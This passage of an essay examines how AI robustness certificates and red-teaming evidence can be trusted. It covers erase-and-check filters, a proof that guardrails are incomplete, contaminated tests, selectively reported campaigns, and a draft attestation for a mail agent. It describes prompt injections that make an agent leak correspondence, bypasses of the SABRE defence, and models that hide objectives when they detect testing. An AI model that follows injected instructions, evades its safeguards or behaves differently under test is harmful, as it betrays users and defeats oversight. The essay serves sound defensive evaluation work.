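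In their 2025 paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet give security. They object that attackers needn't keep to the certified norm, that a certificate doesn't show whether an input has already been attacked, and that small certified regions exclude some changes too faint to see. They worry most about how people will understand the word "guarantee". A hospital that buys a "certifiably robust" scanner may decide it needs no other protection, and the certificate would then have made it less secure.

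The paper accepts the reply that even partial protection has value, but predicts that buyers' false confidence will outweigh that value. This prediction is plausible, but the paper offers no study of buyers who were misled in this way.

The two sides agree on most of the mathematics. Mangal and colleagues make a claim about attackers who stay within a limit, and Cullen and colleagues reply that real attackers may ignore that limit. Where small pixel changes are a real threat, as on the image-upload website mentioned earlier, Mangal and colleagues have the better argument, because their claim is a theorem that nobody will have to retest after each new attack. Attackers then move on to whatever the theorem doesn't cover.

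### What can be proved about language models

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will refuse every harmful request, but researchers have proved narrower claims about filters that screen text.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, defends against attackers who disguise a forbidden request by adding text to it. In the simplest case, the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The system erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs a filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of them must be the forbidden request without the added text, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the system is certain to block the disguised one.

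The proof is simple and holds for any added text, but extending the defense to more kinds of insertion takes many more checks. Covering text added at the end takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert just three tokens anywhere in a message that ends up 100 tokens long, the system has to check 166,751 versions. More checks also cause more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages.

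The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the plain request, and it doesn't cover rewording. Someone attacking the mail agent can write a new message from scratch instead of starting from one that the filter would catch. Later work has extended randomised smoothing to sequences, with a limit on the number of edits instead of the distance between images. This covers deletions and replacements as well as additions, but a complete rewording can easily exceed the limit.

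Another approach is to prove robustness to rewording that preserves a sentence's meaning. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small networks that classify sentences, such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's developers reworded each sentence in many ways and used a separate language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions of a sentence and asked verifiers to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it.

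This proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but an attacker's sentence may fall outside it if the developers didn't think of that wording. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. The classifier itself has about 4,000 parameters. A certifier could accept the result as evidence about that classifier, but not about a chatbot that uses it as a filter.

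### Vassilev's argument against finite guardrails

Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at the US standards institute NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can resist every prompt. Guardrails here include filters, training and any other technical controls that enforce a policy on what the system may do. NIST (2026) announced the proof in June as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

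The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. It can be set out as follows:

1. Guardrails are a finite set of rules that a computer carries out.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. For any such set of rules, there is a true statement about some forbidden prompt that the rules can't prove.
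4. If the rules can't prove that statement, the prompt gets through.
5. So some forbidden prompt gets past any finite set of guardrails.

The first premise is true of all software. Vassilev supports the second by noting that anyone can put harmless text in front of a forbidden prompt to make it longer, so there is no longest forbidden prompt. This argument is reasonable for an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length.

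For the third, Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. The statement is "every program that prints this prompt is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose the rules could prove it for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and print the prompt. Storing $n$ in that program takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. It would have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

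This is a sound result about program lengths if a program can list the forbidden prompts. But the statement the rules can't prove is unrelated to harm. A filter can block a request for malware without computing the length of the shortest program that prints the request.

The fourth premise is therefore the weak one, and the paper doesn't establish it. A filter can block something without a proof. A filter that blocks every prompt, or all but a hundred approved questions, is finite and lets nothing harmful through. Either would make a poor chatbot, but both are counterexamples to the conclusion as stated. The paper also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition none gets through. And the search program has to go through every forbidden prompt up to a given length, which it can do only if some program can already recognise them.

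Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list of all the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, though it would be far too long to build. In one case of the proof, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the rules can't prove the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true.

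The conclusion may still be right for any chatbot useful enough to sell. Vassilev also argues, less formally, that language is endlessly ambiguous and that the same sentence can be a history question or a request for attack instructions. This argument and the twelve broken defences described earlier are together better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

Even if the theorem were completely right, it would not show how hard the prompt is to find. Every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, and people still use passwords because guessing a good one takes too long. A working prompt exists both for a chatbot that an amateur can break in half an hour and for one that a government would need ten years to break. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts, and says the aim should be for "the cost of finding new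 exploits" to exceed attackers' resources.

Help Net Security reports that Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, updating the guardrails for each new prompt that the testers find, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The updates will make attacks harder only if they also stop prompts that the testers haven't found. StruQ and the other defences trained on collections of known attacks failed against new ones, so blocking 500 more prompts may not make the next one any harder to find. The certifier can check by giving fresh attackers the same budget for the old and new versions and comparing how much of it each successful attack used.

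## Evaluation conditions that cannot support a certificate

Sometimes a certifier has to refuse a certificate because of how the developer produced its evidence, regardless of the results. The product may still be good, but under any of the conditions below, the certifier can sign no more than the statement in the middle column.

| Condition | Strongest statement it still permits | What would repair it |
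|---|---|---|
| The testers ran only fixed attacks | These listed attacks failed | Attacks designed against this defence |
| The defence is secret | Attackers who didn't know the defence failed | A full description for the testers, with only replaceable secrets held back |
| The testers' budget was below that of likely attackers | Attacks costing up to this amount failed | A larger budget, or a claim limited to weaker attackers |
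| The report gives averages in place of worst cases | Attacks succeeded this often on average | Results for each attack and each target, with a target counted as broken if any attack succeeded |
| The tested system differs from the deployed one | The tested system gave this result | Attacks on the system on sale |
| The developer trained on the test attacks | The system resists attacks it has already met | New attacks that the developer hasn't seen |
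| The developer chose which results to report | At least one series of attacks gave this result | A record of every series, and a new one announced in advance |
| The developer made repairs after the test | The earlier attack no longer works | A new adaptive attack on the repaired system |

An average success rate across different attacks cannot support a certificate, because an attacker would choose the kind that works best. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 kinds of attack on five open models. On one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time overall, but 37.5% of the time when the attacker had planted material in the model's memory or in the documents it looks up.

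### When the tested system isn't the one on sale

A product's name may not identify a single system. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. A certificate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have covered two different models that day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document that accompanied the update, distinguishes the two by month. Paying users can also choose how much effort the August version puts into an answer. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting because most use takes place there, but an attacker can try every setting.

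If the mail company gives its agent a newer language model a week after the certifier signs, the agent could become easier to attack even if the new model does better on every ordinary benchmark. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 85.2% to 96.7% between the May and June versions of its default chat model, then fell to 90.1% with the August version of Sol, which gave better answers to medical questions. (OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users and is looking into the difference.) These results show that one safety score can fall while other scores improve, though the conversations don't test resistance to someone trying to steal correspondence.

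The company might offer to rerun the certifier's attacks on the new version. This is worth doing, since one success could show that the new version is not robust. But the testers designed those attacks against the old version, so they are fixed rather than adaptive attacks on the new one. The attestation should lapse until someone tests the new version with attacks designed for it.

A few changes are safe by simple logic. If the company lowers its limit on messages per sender from 100 to 50, every attack that is still possible was possible before, so the old claim holds. The company can't make that argument if it rewords the hidden instructions or gives the agent access to a calendar.

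A developer that rents its language model from another firm may not know when that firm has updated the model. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues raised this concern, which the team had missed in its literature review. The team added a requirement that auditors identify the outside components a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

Developers also switch off safeguards for testing, often for the good reason that a filter can hide weaknesses in the model behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of the model without the full production safeguards and states that they measure one layer of robustness. A failure in such a test doesn't show that the product fails, since a filter might have caught the attack.

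An attack that fails against the bare model may still succeed against the product, because the product adds more than safeguards that block things. It has mailboxes, tools and stored conversations that the bare model lacked, and each gives an attacker another way in. Some safeguards also change what the model reads. For instance, a filter that adds a warning to suspicious mail lets the attacker influence where the warning appears. The certifier can report a clean result for the model, but certifying the product requires attacks on the product.

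### Attacks the developer trained on

Suppose the mail company downloads 1,000 published prompt injections, trains its agent to ignore them, and reports that none of them works. The result is true, but the agent may have learned their wording and not the tricks behind them. To find out, the certifier could ask people who haven't seen the list to write 200 new messages that use the same tricks. If 30 of them cause a leak, the success rate is 15%, and the company got zero mostly because it tested the agent on the messages used to train it.

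A developer can contaminate a test without training on it. If the developer runs the test's attacks after every change to its filter and keeps only the changes that lower their success rate, the filter will gradually fit those attacks. A developer may also unknowingly train on published attacks that were in the text it collected from the web.

Even a properly used test can stop being useful once models score near its maximum. OpenAI introduced harder tests of forbidden content because models scored too high on the old ones for the results to be very informative. Its August document also reports a test of known prompt injections, on which four model versions scored between 99.8% and 100%. Those scores barely distinguish the versions, and in its description of the test OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the models on similar attacks.

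Guo and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested a detector that looks for signs of attack in a model's internal states. They trained it on all but one of 40 kinds of attack, tested it on the remaining kind, and repeated this for each kind. The detector caught 81.1% of the held-out attacks and raised false alarms on 0.70% of harmless inputs. When they left out a whole category of five kinds, it caught 78.1%. These figures are more trustworthy than a score on familiar attacks, but they cover only fixed attacks, because Guo and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

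A certifier can use a set of secret attacks for certification only once, because after the developer has seen which messages worked and repaired its agent, the set is as contaminated as a published one.

### Twenty campaigns and one report

The mail company hires twenty teams to attack its agent, and nineteen make it leak. The company sends the certifier only the twentieth team's report, which is accurate but leaves the certifier unaware that the other teams succeeded.

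In the earlier section on statistics, one clean campaign with a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one raised the probability that a defence holds up from 20% to 69%. That assumed the company would have reported the campaign whatever happened. If it can choose among twenty independent campaigns, an unsafe agent will produce at least one clean report with probability

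$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

An acceptable agent will almost certainly produce a clean report too. The clean report is therefore nearly as likely from an unacceptable agent as from an acceptable one, and it raises the probability that the agent is acceptable only from 20% to 22%. If the certifier learns about the other nineteen campaigns, it can skip this calculation and try their attacks. An attack that works on enough mailboxes refutes the claim.

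Developers have selected results like this in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by comparing their answers, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. The site ranked general quality, not robustness, but choosing the best of many noisy results inflates either kind of score.

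Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden tries a published lead could survive, which depends on how similar the tries were. If all twenty teams ran the same program, they would mostly succeed or fail together, so the company would gain little by choosing among them. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions of a model require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider knows neither the number of tries nor their similarity, so the method gives a range of conditional answers. For example, a lead might survive up to 17 hidden versions if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56. On one public leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than its neighbour in the ranking lacked statistical support even without any hidden tries.

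The method doesn't cover versions that a developer creates in response to earlier results, as when a company attacks its system, repairs it and attacks it again. Suppose the mail company made a repair after each campaign that found a leak, and stopped at the first clean campaign. Even if none of the repairs made any difference, it would have an 88% chance of getting a clean campaign by the twentieth. The company could fairly object that the earlier failures no longer matter because only the last version is on sale, but the clean campaign would still be weak evidence that the repairs worked.

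In both cases, the remedy is a new campaign on the final version. The certifier announces this campaign in advance and counts its result, whatever it is. The company should also tell the certifier about every campaign before it starts, including any it later abandons. Invoices from outside testers and the server's logs would help the certifier check that the company has reported them all.

### Repairs without a new attack

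SABRE, a defence for image classifiers, processes each image before an adversarially trained network labels it. Its developers claimed it was three times as robust as the best existing defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by removing an unnecessary approximation from the test code and running the attack for longer.

The developers responded by rounding the pixel values, with code that made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples. Carlini bypassed this with one more line of code. The third version seemed to keep 90% accuracy on small colour photographs, because another rounding step had reduced the gradient to zero. Carlini ignored that step while searching for attacks, and accuracy fell to 0%. When he ran the standard attack on the fourth version, accuracy rose to 100%, so he reversed the attack's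 direction and accuracy fell to 4%.

Anyone who reran only the standard attack on the third or fourth version would have concluded that the repair worked. SABRE is an extreme case, since its original tests already failed several of the consistency checks described earlier. It doesn't show how often repairs fail in general.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes AI agents taking turns attacking and repairing ordinary software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds and met its full objective in only two. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker then read the repair and found a way past it. The result that is probably more useful to a certifier is that at least one other attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 checks made after the original attack had been stopped. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't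 independent, and models may be harder or easier to repair than software.

Testers of AI models don't always get to attack the repaired version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. A certifier in that position could write that an earlier version failed and that nobody had independently tested the final one, but couldn't say that the weakness was fixed.

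OpenAI promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Retesting them is necessary, but it supports only the narrow statement in the table. The security vendor Penligent says that, according to the same system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch and expected further work to uncover similar ones. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks and plans to continue the search after release. If the search includes the latest repairs, it is the kind of new attack a certifier should ask for.

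The mail company faces the same issue after the three-message trick defeats its agent. It adds a filter that reads whole threads, confirms that the three messages no longer work, and asks the certifier to reverse its refusal because the only known weakness is gone. But under the stopping rule, Birch's testers stopped on the fourth day, when they confirmed the leak, so they may have missed other weaknesses that the remaining 16 days of work would have revealed. Attackers can also target the new filter, and the certifier should start the full 20 days again.

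Some repairs need less evidence. If the company removes the agent's ability to send anything outside the customer's own account, the certifier can confirm most of the change by reading the code and the permissions. The repair doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack, so a cleverly worded message can't defeat it.

### When the test code produces the conclusion

Repairs to test code carry the same risk. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe errors they found in their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small language models. Their program edited the benchmark questions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording a question shouldn't change the score, but changing its meaning usually should.

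Several errors produced results that looked perfectly reasonable:

- The program saved one kind of edit in a place that the scoring code never read. On two benchmarks, the models received the original question every time, so they would have seemed completely stable under rewording.
- The code that extracted one model's answers could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong.
- One model scored 99% on a test of social bias. It looked extremely fair, but the scoring was upside down, and the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
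- The scoring code looked only at the 50 most likely next words. The two words it needed usually weren't among them, so it fell back on a default answer.

The last error produced a false finding. The team's main measure divided the effect of changing a question's meaning by the larger of the two effects of rewording it, with a minimum of 0.01 in the denominator. Because of the default answers, the effects of rewording were exactly zero, while the effect of changing the meaning was 0.2. The model's answers contributed almost nothing to the resulting ratio of $0.2/0.01=20$, which would otherwise suggest that the benchmark responds strongly to meaning and ignores wording. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing the unread edits, and they found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

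An attack test could fail in the same way. If the mail company's program puts its hostile instructions in a field the agent never reads, it will log 1,000 attacks and no leaks. Running the program on an undefended agent would expose this mistake, but only if both runs use the same code path.

Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of every error they found. Each entry should give the wrong result as a reader would have seen it, how the auditors discovered the error, whether an earlier fix had introduced it, and how much the main figure changed once it was corrected. A certifier could reasonably require such a history from developers and keep one for its own tests. The evidence comes from one team, two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could earn the team's top rating,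 because that rating required two checks that the team had only proposed.

### The audit gap and the record of broken defences

Seth and Sankarapu describe a more general mismatch between what governments want developers to show and what outsiders can check. They rank access to an AI system on five levels, starting with observing its behaviour and reading its documentation. For each law or guideline, they estimate the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes and the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

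In a review of 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, all seven of those examined most closely had an audit gap for at least one claim. The ratings rest partly on the reviewers' judgement, and the reviewers checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. But the idea of an audit gap applies easily to a certificate. There is a gap if a claim covers attackers who know how the mail filter works and the certifier has seen only the company's report.

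A gap like this can lead to what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile assurance, which rests on the uncheckable or poorly supported claims described earlier. Such a claim may still be true. But a model that conceals an objective during every test leaves the same record as a model with no such objective, so they also want evidence from inside the model. For bounds on robustness, however, they rate behavioural evidence as "sufficient".

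Behavioural evidence can support a robustness bound if the bound names the attack, as in "Messages from this program make the agent leak in at most 0.3% of attempts." Another tester can check this by running the program and counting the leaks, and studying the model's internal states would add little. The developers of defences that were later broken often had good evidence for claims like this, but attackers disproved the much wider claim that other attacks would succeed no more often.

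Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives helps explain why the wider claim is difficult. The robust classifier and the rounding classifier produced identical reports under the gradient attack, just as an honest model and a deceptive one might give identical answers to a set of questions. The two classifiers could be told apart with a few thousand random changes, but more questions may never expose a model that detects that it is being tested. Behavioural tests are therefore the right kind of evidence about attackers if the search is strong enough. A regulator who reads "sufficient" as covering every allowed attack would repeat the mistake that the broken defences exposed.

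Seth and Sankarapu suggest that regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if better evidence can't be made reproducible, and a certifier can do the same.

### A draft attestation

Suppose the mail company has installed its thread filter and new tests have found no leak. The certifier could then sign the following. The details are invented, but each row gives information a careful buyer would otherwise have to request.

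| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the mail agent, with the thread filter on, and with the language model, hidden instructions, tools and settings listed in the annex. |
| Claim | The agent discloses correspondence from no more than 5% of mailboxes under the conditions below. |
| Threat model | The attacker knows how the agent and filter work but not the hidden instructions, and may send each mailbox 100 messages, including attachments. |
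| Attacks and effort | Three testers worked for 20 days each and sent 52,000 messages to practice mailboxes. They could see the filter's scores. In an earlier trial, the same team found nine of ten planted weaknesses. |
| Result | The testers then used their best attacks on 80 new mailboxes chosen at random and read every reply. None leaked. With 95% confidence, these attacks would succeed on at most 3.7% of such mailboxes. Other attacks may do better. |
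| Earlier tests | The company disclosed six earlier campaigns. Four broke earlier versions. The annex describes all six. |
| Exclusions | We did not test attackers who control the customer's account, mail in languages other than English and Polish, or harms other than disclosure. |
| Expiry | Three months after signature. |
| Events that void it | Any change to the system described above, including a change by a supplier; disclosure of the hidden instructions; a repeatable attack that breaks the claim; or proof that the company withheld test results. |

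The claim and the result are separate because the result measures particular attacks, while the claim covers every attack the threat model allows. By signing, the certifier states that it judges the search for attacks good enough to support the claim. Readers can disagree after looking at the rows on effort and earlier tests.

The three-month expiry period is also a judgement. OpenAI's default chat model changed in May, June and August of 2026, so a one-year certificate would outlast many such products, and new attacks appear even when the product stays the same. A mathematical certificate needs no such expiry date, though a change to the classifier would still invalidate it.

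Withdrawal of an attestation usually implies that someone found a fault, while expiry doesn't. The certifier should keep a public list of its attestations that shows which have expired, which have lapsed after an update, and which it has withdrawn because of a successful attack or withheld evidence. Otherwise, a customer with an old copy of an attestation can't tell whether it is still valid.

A certificate that said only "certified robust" would leave out these details, so nobody could prove it wrong. If a customer's mailbox leaked, the company could reply that the attacker was unusually skilled or that the certificate was for an older version. With the longer text, a customer who makes 20 of 80 mailboxes leak under the stated conditions has shown that the claim is false.

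### Too narrow to be useful, or too reassuring?

A buyer might reasonably find the long version useless. The owner of a small firm, for example, wants to know whether to connect the agent to the company's mail, and can't judge whether 52,000 messages is a lot. The certificate also covers only one version for three months, and an update could void it sooner.

The first part of this objection has a fairly good answer. Safes are sold with ratings for how long they resist someone with particular tools, and buyers use the ratings without knowing how to break into a safe. Insurers and security specialists can read the details for them. A certifier could also summarize the attestation in one sentence, such as "three skilled testers found no way to steal mail from this version in 20 days".

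Frequent updates are a harder problem. The company could keep a certified version in service for three months while other customers get the newer ones. OpenAI's continued use of its July models in Codex suggests that running two versions at once is practical. But the certified version would miss repairs for newly discovered attacks. It would probably be best to let the company install urgent repairs, with the attestation marked as suspended on the public list until someone has attacked the repaired version. If a company can't accept either arrangement, its product changes too fast to certify this way.

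Other critics worry that any certificate, however well worded, will make buyers careless. Most people will see a badge on a website and never open the annex. Cullen and colleagues raised this worry about mathematical certificates, and Desai's example of customers mistaking a narrow assessment for a general endorsement also applies here. Because of a certificate, a firm that had kept its most sensitive letters away from the agent might give it access to everything.

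The certifier can reduce this risk by forbidding badges and requiring the company to quote the summary sentence, the expiry date and the main exclusion together, but that won't make people read them. Whether the certificate does more good than harm depends on what buyers would otherwise have relied on. It helps a business that would have trusted the company's claim that "attacks succeed less than 1% of the time", but may leave a more cautious buyer worse off. This favours giving such attestations to professional buyers, who can write the exclusions and expiry date into their contracts, before making them a public label.
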